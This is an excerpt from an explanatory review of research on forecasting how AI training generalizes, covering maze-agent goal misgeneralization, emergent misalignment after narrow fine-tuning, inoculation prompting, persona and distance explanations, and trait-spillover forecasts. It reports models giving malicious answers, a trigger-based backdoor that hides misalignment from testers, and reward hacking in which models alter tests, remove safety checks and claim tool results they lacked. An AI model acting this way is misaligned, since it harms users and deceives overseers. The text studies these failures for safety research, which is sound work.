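| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the middle row, red and diamond each reach 0.75 in the first stage. A red cross then already has a value of 0.75, so only 0.75 remains to be learned: red gains 0.25 and cross gains 0.50. The diamond stays at 0.75. Offered a green diamond and a green cross, this agent should reach the diamond first 44% of the time and the cross first 35% of the time. With the stages reversed, the forecast is 31% for the diamond and 51% for the cross.

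The real method also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It has 57 adjustable numbers, of which 55 determine the similarities and the other two are τ and a common starting value. Brown and Young fitted one set of these numbers to the choices of all 298 agents. Of these agents, 190 were additional ones that had trained with a distractor, a second object that earned no reward.

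### How good the forecasts were

Brown and Young measured the error of each forecast with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the observed share of each outcome and q is the forecast share. A perfect forecast scores 0. They compared the method with versions that used only part of the training history. The table gives average errors on agents they had left out of the fitting.

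| Forecast | Random quarter of training histories | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The middle column is the hardest test, because Brown and Young set all 57 numbers without using any agent trained on two goals. Even so, the error was about half what it would be if every outcome were given an equal chance. However, the two-stage agents had the same kind of network and mazes as the agents used for fitting, and their goals came from the same set of objects. The test therefore covers new combinations of familiar training stages, which is a fairly mild change.

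No forecast based on one score per object could have been perfect. Even scores fitted directly to each agent's choices had an error of 0.092 on the full data, compared with 0.151 for latent policy gradients. The method therefore achieved about 79% of the error reduction that such scores allow, relative to a forecast of equal chances. Knowing the order of training improved forecasts little on average, although the order had large effects on some agents.

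The method correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often for 87.7% of pairs, counting mazes where it reached neither. When Brown and Young excluded those mazes, accuracy was 79.0%. The lower figure probably includes more pairs that the agent rarely pursued, where a small difference in visits becomes a large difference in percentages. Both figures come from agents that were also used to fit the method.

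Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that having many similar training histories partly makes up for this, but in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, changing only the seed could change an agent's preferences. If Brown and Young's agents vary in the same way, some of the remaining error is due to chance, and no forecast based on training history could remove it.

### Would people have guessed?

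These forecasts came from a model fitted to tens of thousands of results from similar agents. They support the claim that some measurement can forecast how a network generalizes, but they don't show that people can. Brown and Young did not ask people to make the same forecasts, so any comparison between people and the model has to be informal.

Many people might say they would have expected an old preference to survive if nothing discourages it, or a CoinRun agent to head for the place where it had always found the coin, but that is easy to think once the results are known. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, asks whether anyone could have predicted the CoinRun result and suggests that agents tend to learn the simpler goal, but it was written after the result was known and did not test the idea. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability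 results*, TurnTrout describes a better procedure, in which members of a team studying the cheese-seeking agent each wrote down their predictions in advance to guard against hindsight.

Most people would have predicted some other results wrongly. Someone who expected agents to go by shape, as children do with new names, would have been right about most of Brown and Young's agents but wrong about Langosco and colleagues' experiment with a yellow gem. Few people would expect an agent's choice between a line and a gem to change when the line turns from red to green. The change makes sense to someone who knows how computers store colour, but that is knowledge about the network's input, which people can't get by imagining themselves in the maze.

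The scores contradict the naive expectation that an agent will behave erratically out of distribution. Brown and Young say one might also naively expect it to pursue the last goal it was trained on. That guess is close to the version of their method that used only the last stage, which had an error of 0.207 on held-out training histories, compared with 0.153 for the full method.

### From mazes to large models

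The maze agents began with random weights and trained only in mazes, so they had no way to learn that a coin is valuable or that a line is a kind of shape. Their mistakes are therefore weak evidence of what a network with richer concepts would do. A large language model already has many such concepts from pre-training, which may make the intended goal easier to learn.

Shah and colleagues give an example from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model that is now several generations old. They prompted it with ten worked examples in which the model's replies requested the values of two unknown variables and then calculated a sum. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" before giving the answer. Gopher had certainly been trained on a great deal of arithmetic, but it still followed a pattern that fitted all ten examples and that a person would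 be unlikely to adopt. The examples were in the prompt and did not change the model's weights, so this kind of learning differs from the maze agents'.

The finding most likely to carry over to large models is that a system's goals can depend on its whole training history. Developers also train large models in stages, and Brown and Young chose their design with this in mind. The method will be harder to transfer because it needs a list of features that make up every goal, and goals such as "help the customer" have no obvious equivalent of colour and shape. It also needs many trained systems to estimate its parameters. Brown and Young could train 298 small networks, but as Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out, nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model hundreds of times to find out what else it might have learned.

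## Narrow fine-tuning that changes a language model's wider behaviour

Fine-tuning an existing language model is much cheaper than training one from scratch, so researchers can change a large model's behaviour in one narrow area and test what else changes. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure computer code, also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The training data contained only coding requests, so it fitted at least two rules: write insecure code but otherwise behave as before, or behave badly in general. The experiment therefore tests which rule the model's inductive bias favours.

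### The insecure-code experiment

The training data contained 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each answered with code that had a security flaw. In one example, reproduced in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the program should accept web addresses only from a company's own site. The code leaves out a backslash, so it would also accept evil-mycompany.com, which anyone could register.

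Betley and colleagues then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or told it that they felt bored. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave troubling answers about 20% of the time, according to Kowatek's news report *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*. The researchers had picked questions that might bring out such answers, so the figure does not estimate how often they occur in ordinary use.

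*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Flawed code alone is therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the request that the code answers also matters. In another version, the training data had insecure code only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that this model behaved normally without the trigger and badly with it, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

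Before publishing, the team described possible results to AI safety researchers and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. After publication, some commenters called the finding obvious. The commentary *on emergent misalignment* quotes the reply of Owain Evans, one of the team, that researchers who did not know the results had not expected them. The survey is better evidence about foresight than the informal guesses about CoinRun, because the team collected the answers in advance. At least in this case, it counts against the claim that people can use what they know of a network's training to predict how it will generalize.

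### Bad advice, odd tastes and cheating

Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that these caused misalignment more often than insecure code did. One model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers were coherent. The coherence matters because some models fine-tuned on insecure code had given confused answers, which are hard to interpret.

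Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the result to eight kinds of advice, including law, careers and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions in each field and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Correct answers did not cause broad misalignment, but both kinds of wrong answer did, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect answers, 25% incorrect answers were enough to cause some misalignment for health advice, but code required 75%.

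Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also lead a model to give misaligned answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave some misaligned answers, while a model trained on popular tastes did not.

Reward hacking is a more realistic source of bad examples. It means earning reward through a flaw in how the reward is calculated, for instance by altering the tests that check a program. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that reward hacking learned in a company's production-style reinforcement learning spread to other misconduct. Wang and colleagues found a more limited effect in a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks. The model scored 0% for misalignment on their main test, but it more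 often claimed to have results from tools it could not use and removed safety checks that got in the way of a task.

### Why models learn the broad change

Evans suggested in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that training pushes the model to behave maliciously in one area but nothing pushes it to stay aligned elsewhere. This explains why training does not prevent the broad change, but not why the change occurs.

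Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one, based on measures of how efficient and stable each solution is. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the narrow solution by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for how the size of the training steps changed over time. They searched for a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but stayed better behaved in general. The differences between runs shrank towards zero as they tested on more questions. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted the bad examples, the worse it behaved elsewhere.

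These results suggest an inductive bias towards the broad rule, though Zhang and colleagues tried different schedules with only one model and one dataset. Wang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments also suggest this bias. They rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers in four areas and found broad misalignment in many of them. A reward carries much less information than a written example of bad advice, so they concluded that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

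The effect may also arise partly because any further training weakens a model's safety training, but this can't be the whole cause. Wang and colleagues found the effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and training the ordinary version on correct advice did not produce it.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

The educational control suggests a way to limit the spread. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave that instruction out when they use the model. Tan and colleagues first tried this on harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When the training examples came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions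 in English, but still often in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

Fine-tuning with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The content of the instruction mattered. For insecure code, an instruction that described code with subtle errors worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors did not.

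Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the training replies less surprising. Fine-tuning lowers a loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the training reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model would give a piece of insecure code a probability of 1% without the instruction and 80% with it. The loss is then 4.6 without the instruction and 0.2 with it, so training has much less to change when the instruction is included. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that brought out the bad behaviour more strongly before training suppressed it better afterwards, as this explanation predicts.

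*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method reduced misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments. It also reports that the method fails when no instruction can bring out the behaviour, for example because the model refuses to write hate speech, and that it tends to make the behaviour conditional instead of removing it. After training, instructions that resemble the original one can bring the behaviour back, even if they mean the opposite. Tan and colleagues had already found that telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could make it misaligned on other subjects. A developer who tested only with the usual instructions would miss this behaviour.

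### The persona account

*The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of the AI company Anthropic, offers an explanation for both emergent misalignment and inoculation. To predict human-written text, a model has to learn how people and fictional characters of many kinds speak and act. Later training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this account, a training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that request.

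In its strictest form, the account treats fine-tuning as an update of probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(examples | character) × P(character)

The table works through this with invented numbers for a model that sees insecure code nobody asked for.

| Character | Probability at the start | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
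| Helpful and careful | 98% | 1% | 58% | 3% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 20% | 18% | 15% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 80% | 24% | 82% |

A malicious character also has views about humans and about ruling the world, so training a model on the code brings out those views too. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters might write it 80% of the time. The examples would then favour none of them, so their probabilities would not change. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play and learns to act, not to bully. They consider the strict Bayesian version somewhat too strong, but think the general picture is useful.

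The same reasoning covers cases unrelated to harm. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds also gave 38 as the number of US states, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. A writer who used those bird names would probably have given the same number, but no simple rule about birds would produce it.

Wang and colleagues also looked for evidence inside the models, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at once. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad examples. The one with the strongest influence on misalignment responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models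 made them behave better. It also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the usual test found no misalignment. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that similar internal directions form early in pre-training and can still change a model's behaviour after all its later training.

These experiments show that fine-tuning uses something the model learned from text about people, but calling it a persona is an interpretation. Many of the other influential features related to sarcasm or satire, and a tendency to write like a villain need not include a whole character with settled views.

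The account fits some of the training data less well. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from an internet forum. Answers with many downvotes caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers to the same questions also did, to a lesser extent. It is hard to see what the upvoted answers have in common with a villain. Some erosion of safety training may explain this result better.

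### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues argue that talk of an evil persona hides a simpler pattern, in which misalignment spreads furthest to prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training prompts. They recorded each model's activations (the numbers its layers produce while it processes a text) before any fine-tuning, and averaged them over the training prompts. The distance of a test prompt is then

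distance = 1 − cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and the training average

They tested 12 combinations of model and dataset on 822 questions from real conversations, chosen because a harmful answer was possible. Another language model, GPT-5.4, scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100. After fine-tuning, answers to more distant questions tended to be less harmful, with an average Spearman's rho of −0.73. This pattern was nearly absent before fine-tuning, when the average was −0.07.

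The correlation makes individual questions look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance, put them in groups of up to 20 and correlated the groups' averages, which cancels out much of the variation between single questions. They also reported the layer that gave the best correlation in each case, though the pattern appeared in many layers. For three of the four datasets, open-ended questions, which leave more room for a harmful answer, were closer to the training data. This may explain the correlation for those datasets, but not for insecure code, where the researchers found no link between open-endedness and distance.

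Zhang and colleagues' separate analysis gives an idea of how well the method might work for single questions. They used activations from before fine-tuning to predict how well behaved a model's answers to each question would be afterwards. These predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation. But the researchers had to fit them to scores from models that were already fine-tuned, so a developer could not make these predictions before training.

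The form of the examples also had a large effect. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, so that a question about musical taste became a request for a function that returns a favourite kind of music. They also rewrote insecure code as advice. On average, the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on the usual questions than the advice versions, although the content was the same. The format should have mattered less if training selected a character purely by what the examples imply about the writer.

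Earlier work had found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice shared an internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, where the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77 in the Olmo model. The similarity was only −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code. In the model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction lowered misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. A monitor built to detect one kind of emergent misalignment could therefore miss another.

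They then compared fine-tuning with telling a model to be evil and with showing it eight evil answers in the prompt. The table gives the correlation between distance and harm for four models, this time on 2,000 unfiltered questions.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
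| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not cause a general switch to an evil persona. This is convincing for three of the models. But in Olmo, instructing the model to be evil produced the same pattern as fine-tuning, so the pattern alone does not rule out a persona.

Their harm scores are also imprecise. GPT-5.4's scores correlated at only 0.60 with the researchers' own ratings of 200 answers, and its agreement with two other language models was similar. Random errors would usually weaken a correlation with distance rather than create one, but a shared tendency to judge some kinds of question harshly could distort it. All the training used written examples, so the results may not apply to reinforcement learning.

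The two explanations can both be partly right. The persona account mainly explains which behaviour spreads, while the distance account explains which prompts it spreads to. A model's activations also come from training on human text, so two prompts may have similar activations because people associate them. Li and colleagues' results count most strongly against a version of the persona account in which the model becomes one consistent villain. They are compatible with a version in which the model behaves like a villain mostly in conversations that resemble the fine-tuning examples.

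### Whether the spread is human-like

People also draw broad conclusions from narrow acts. A client who found that a programmer hid flaws in one piece of software would probably distrust that programmer's other work, and perhaps their advice about money. But someone who practised writing flawed code would not normally come to admire dictators. The model's broad change in behaviour looks more like an observer's new opinion of the programmer than like a change in the programmer. We would expect this on the persona account, since pre-training teaches a model to predict what a writer will say next.

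Some of the details do not look human in either sense. Few people would take a fondness for bad recorder music as a sign of malice, or change their opinion of an adviser because the same advice arrived as a Python function. Li and colleagues made 200 versions of each of eight questions by adding a few random characters or word fragments to the end. These additions barely change what a question means, but the average harm score for a question varied by more than 50 points between versions. Distance did not predict these changes, but a direction fitted to the harm scores on other questions did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

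None of these studies showed people the training examples and asked what else the writer would say. This would be easy to test. Participants could read twenty pieces of insecure code or bad medical advice, then estimate how likely the same author would be to give various answers to the test questions. If their estimates matched the fine-tuned model's rates on each question, the model would have generalized as people do, in the sense that matters for prediction. The survey of researchers is not a substitute, because it asked them about a language model rather than a person. They might have failed to expect the result only because they had not thought of treating the model as a character.

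### Answers and goals

Most of these experiments grade a single reply to a question. They can show that a model recommends robbing a bank, but not that it has a learned goal. Wang and colleagues excluded answers that seemed satirical or absurd from their main score. Models trained on obviously bad advice gave more of these answers, so part of the change is in tone.

The reward-hacking tests come closer to measuring goals because they let the model act. The o3-mini model that cheated gave no malicious answers on the main test but removed safety checks more often than a version trained with a stricter grader. A developer who relied on its answers would have judged it harmless. But the model might remove a check to get a high score, to avoid supervision or just to finish the task as quickly as possible. To tell these goals apart, researchers would need choice tests like the ones Brown and Young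 gave their maze agents.

It is also unclear how deep the change goes. Wang and colleagues almost completely realigned a misaligned GPT-4o with just over a hundred examples of secure code, which suggests the change is shallow. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly quick recovery in its own experiments was largely due to a difference in the length of the training replies. When the lengths were matched, models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

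If the persona account were complete, someone who knew the Assistant's character would know its goals. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the account is complete. They argue that training tends to reuse what a model has already learned, so adapting a character should be easier than building a separate source of goals. Much longer reinforcement learning could weaken that argument. They also report a result that is hard to interpret. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. Asked to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's, the model assigned a probability of 88% to the outcome that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Before post-training, the model typically assigned about 50% to each.

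Marks and colleagues also describe how a system could have a goal that none of its characters has. A model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch to a different character whenever a user seemed bored. Each character would be easy to understand, and none would be trying to hold the user's attention, but the system as a whole would. They expect a simple goal of this kind to be easy to guess from the training process. In that case, knowing what the training rewarded would help predict the goal, and understanding the characters would add little.

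## Forecasting how trained behaviour will generalize

Researchers proposed the persona and distance accounts of emergent misalignment after seeing the results. Forecasting results is harder, because a forecast can turn out to be wrong. Several studies from 2026 trained language models to show one trait, measured the changes in their other traits (called spillover), and scored forecasts of those changes.

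### Spillover among 24 traits

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured how inducing one trait in a model affected others, across 24 traits including cooperation, narcissism, power-seeking and compliance with harmful requests. They induced each trait in up to four ways: asking for it in a system prompt (standing instructions given before a conversation), showing the model eight examples, fine-tuning it on 50 example answers, and using reinforcement learning to reward answers that showed the trait.

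The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, the base version of the same model from before post-training, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, which has 120 billion. Only Qwen3.5-9B went through all four procedures. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100, using at least 100 test questions per trait. After a transformation that stretches differences near the ends of the scale, the calculation was

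spillover from A to B = (average score on B after inducing A − average score on B before) / standard deviation of scores on B

Each combination of model and method gives a spillover matrix, a table with a row for each induced trait and a column for each measured trait. With 24 traits, the table has 24 entries for intended changes and 552 for spillovers. The average spillover from a training run was typically about a quarter as large as the intended change.

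The researchers compared several ways of forecasting the fine-tuning matrices. The table shows Spearman's rho between each forecast and the observed spillover. The rows cover slightly different sets of runs because the base model had no system prompt.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with fine-tuning spillover |
|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| System prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
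| Average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the trait on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with its best instructions | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on examples that target no trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own predictions | 0.24 |
| Spillover in the opposite direction, from B to A | 0.18 |

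Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of the variance in one ranking that the other accounts for, so a rho of 0.35 means about an eighth and a rho of 0.71 means about half. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, a forecast with a rho of 0.35 would correctly identify the larger of two randomly chosen entries about 62% of the time, and one with a rho of 0.71 about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing.

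Repeating the experiment on other models gave the best forecast. Those models trained on the same examples, so some of the agreement between models may come from the examples. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that no set of written answers expresses only one trait. An answer written to show narcissism, for instance, may also be unusually confident or long.

The third row of the table is more surprising, because that forecast did much better than Claude while assuming that fine-tuning on cooperation has the same side effects as fine-tuning on anything else. Hunter and colleagues call these shared side effects drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift made the model claim sentience more often, refuse fewer harmful requests and show less concern for the user. Across the 24 traits, it correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the post-trained one. Much of the predictable spillover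 in this model may therefore come from fine-tuning partly undoing post-training, whatever the new examples contain.

Spillover also depended on how the trait was induced. Prompting with eight examples predicted the spillover from fine-tuning well for the base model (0.67) but poorly for its post-trained version (0.16). Hunter and colleagues think the persona account is broadly right, but it does not explain why fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the same trait have such different side effects.

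### Forecasts by language models

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could read the trait definitions, test questions and scoring rules when it made its forecasts, but not the results. Hunter and colleagues gave it ten sets of instructions. In some, they told it to assume a particular theory, such as the persona account, and in two they let it choose its own approach. The correlations ranged from about 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory clearly led to better forecasts than using none. Claude also made one set of forecasts for all three models, so it could not account for differences in how they drift.

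The three models predicted their own spillover less well than Claude did, getting the direction of change right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) offers a possible reason, which is that language models' descriptions of themselves are generic. A description that would fit most models does little to help predict how one of them will change. In that study, fine-tuning models to predict their own behaviour brought no consistent improvement when they could see the test items.

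### Correlations between traits in people

Some personality traits are correlated in people. For example, narcissistic people are more likely to seek power, and honest, humble people are less likely to be narcissistic. If language models learned these patterns from human text, training a model on one trait should change the others accordingly. Hunter and colleagues listed such correlations from the psychological literature. Claude then turned the list into a full matrix of forecasts by scoring each trait on six underlying factors, so the result is partly a test of Claude's judgment.

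The forecasts reached a rho of 0.32 overall and 0.41 for the pairs most strongly related in people. Hunter and colleagues describe this as roughly half of the predictable signal, because the three models' matrices correlated with one another at only 0.69. Human traits accounted for a smaller share of the variance the models had in common, around a fifth, since 0.32² is about 0.10 and 0.69² is about 0.48.

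The forecast for cooperation was in the wrong direction. Cooperative people tend to be agreeable and considerate, so the forecast implied that training on cooperation would make a model kinder and less willing to help with harm. Instead, compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.84 standard deviations and punitiveness by 0.62, while agreeableness and concern for the user each fell by 0.52. Examples of cooperation may also teach a model to go along with requests, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

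Correlations between human traits also cannot predict spillover that differs by direction, because they measure which traits occur together rather than how changing one affects the other. Training on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, against a forecast of 0.60. Training on narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08, though the forecast was again 0.60.

All these results depend on a single training run for each combination of trait, method and model. One automated judge scored the answers. A second model's scores for 1,200 answers correlated with the judge's at 0.92, but the researchers compared the scores with human ratings only in spot checks. Some pairs of traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, also overlap in meaning, so part of the spillover between them is not out of distribution. Two of the three models are small, and much larger ones may behave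 differently.

### Why descriptions of values are poor guides

Fine-tuning every relevant model on every trait is expensive, so developers would prefer a forecast that doesn't require it. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for such a forecast using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They trained four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 49 of these values one at a time, once with example answers and once with pairs of answers in which one followed the value better.

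They then tested each model on situations in which two values called for different actions. If a is how far the model favoured a value before training and a′ how far it did so afterwards, the effect was

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if it rose, or (a′ − a) / a if it fell

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the remaining gap, so it scores 0.25. One that falls from 0.6 to 0.45 scores −0.25.

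The researchers forecast these effects from how similar the values were under five measures. The simplest compared embeddings of the values' written descriptions, and had a correlation of only 0.05 with the observed effects. The best measures used the base model's activations and reached 0.45. One of these compares the values' persona vectors. A value's persona vector is the average activation for answers that support the value minus the average for answers that oppose it. Another estimates the direction in which training on those answers would push the activations.

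Liu and colleagues conclude that the spread of values depends on patterns of behaviour that the descriptions leave out. "Being honest about people's work" and "being kind about people's work" have similar wording, for example, but could require opposite answers to a bad poem. Applying the same embedding method to example answers instead of descriptions produced much better forecasts, though still worse than those from activations. Much of the improvement therefore came from using examples of behaviour, which doesn't require inspecting the model's internal workings.

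The study gives a ceiling of 0.89 for the correlation that forecasts of this kind can reach. Similarity is the same in both directions, but training on A may affect B more than training on B affects A. Liu and colleagues therefore estimated the ceiling by correlating each matrix with a symmetrical version of itself. If they made that version by averaging the two directions, a high correlation is partly built in, because each average contains the original entry. Even a matrix whose two directions were unrelated would score about 0.71. The calculation also leaves out chance differences between training runs, which could lower the true ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.89, the best forecast explained about a quarter of the variance that any symmetrical measure could explain (0.20 out of 0.79).

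The same vectors also helped to forecast how well a model returns to its trained values after being made to depart from them. Liu and colleagues trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted text in its replies that went against those values. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors were better at returning to their values, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between written descriptions had a correlation of 0.12, which could easily be due to chance.

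A model's state before any intervention can also help predict the side effects of activation steering, which changes behaviour by adding a direction to the activations while the weights stay fixed. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering three open models towards each of 67 behaviours affected the others. As in fine-tuning, the effect of steering towards behaviour A on behaviour B often differed from the effect of steering towards B on A. Representations from the unsteered model predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease much better than simple baselines did.

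### Forecasting how far a behaviour will spread

Sometimes developers already know that a behaviour spreads from one subject to another and want to know how far. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, using many different training settings. They found that the rate of such answers on the training subject predicted the rate on another:

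Φ⁻¹(rate on new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is −0.5 and β is 0.8 for medical and do-it-yourself advice. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time should give unsafe do-it-yourself advice 31% of the time. If the medical rate is 84%, the do-it-yourself rate should be 62%.

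For each pair of subjects, one line fitted most of the models fairly well. When the researchers fitted the line to four models and used it to forecast the fifth, the median R², the share of variance accounted for, was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophancy. These figures are not comparable with Hunter and colleagues' correlations because this forecasting task is easier. Much of the variation comes from how strongly each model learned the behaviour in the first place, which the forecaster already knows.

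The line can also fail for a particular model or training method. For generalization from extreme sports to medical advice, the slope β was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B but between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models. Training only a model's last three layers also lowered the slope for unsafe answers, so a line fitted to ordinary fine-tuning would overestimate how far the behaviour spreads in a model trained this way.

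*From Data to Behavior* (2026) tried to forecast unintended behaviour before fine-tuning, using the training data and the original model. In one test, the method forecast that the behaviour's rate would be 23.2%, and it rose to 63.4% after fine-tuning. Checks based on keywords or on the meaning of the text forecast 0%. The method could therefore warn a developer that something will change, even if it is a poor guide to how much. It took about 10% to 27% as much computing time as the fine-tuning.

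Earlier training can make such warnings unreliable. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) found that training a model on documents can link two behaviours without visibly changing either. Fine-tuning on one behaviour then brings out the other, even though tests of the model's behaviour just before fine-tuning would have shown nothing unusual.

### What people expect of a model

None of these studies asked people to forecast spillover, but *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalize from a model's answers. Participants judged how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, and then judged again. The study collected 18,972 such judgments, covering 79 kinds of task.

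For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds, but when they did, the pattern was fairly consistent. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, a version of BERT trained on these judgments ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would change their minds more often after a wrong answer than after a right one, as they had in the survey.

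People's expectations could be consistent and still wrong. Llama 2 70B correctly answered an economics question about spending and saving, which made people more confident that it could do a simple sum, but it got the sum wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed at another with almost the same wording. These models are several generations old and the particular mistakes are out of date, but people can still be misled by assuming that skills which go together in people also go together in a model.

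Vafa and colleagues also report that more capable models can mislead people more when mistakes are costly. They scored people's confidence b in an answer by

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α is the penalty for trusting a wrong answer. They then divided the result by the highest possible score. With α at 99, which represents someone who uses a model only when at least 99% sure it will be right, GPT-4 scored 0.379, the lowest of eight models. Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.392.

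This is weak evidence that GPT-4 was worse, because the difference is small, comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and relies on BERT's predictions in place of real people. At such a high α, the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong, so both figures mean that people would have been a little over 60% confident in wrong answers. That overconfidence is better supported than the ranking of the models.

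*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) later examined choices instead of skills. The researchers paid people to make economic decisions, for example about risk or sharing money, and to predict what an AI model would choose on a person's behalf. In every problem, people's predictions were on average much closer to the average human choice than to the model's. Individuals also tended to predict that the model would choose what they had chosen themselves. People apparently predict a model's choices by imagining what they would do, which works only to the extent that the model chooses as they would.

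### The limit set by chance

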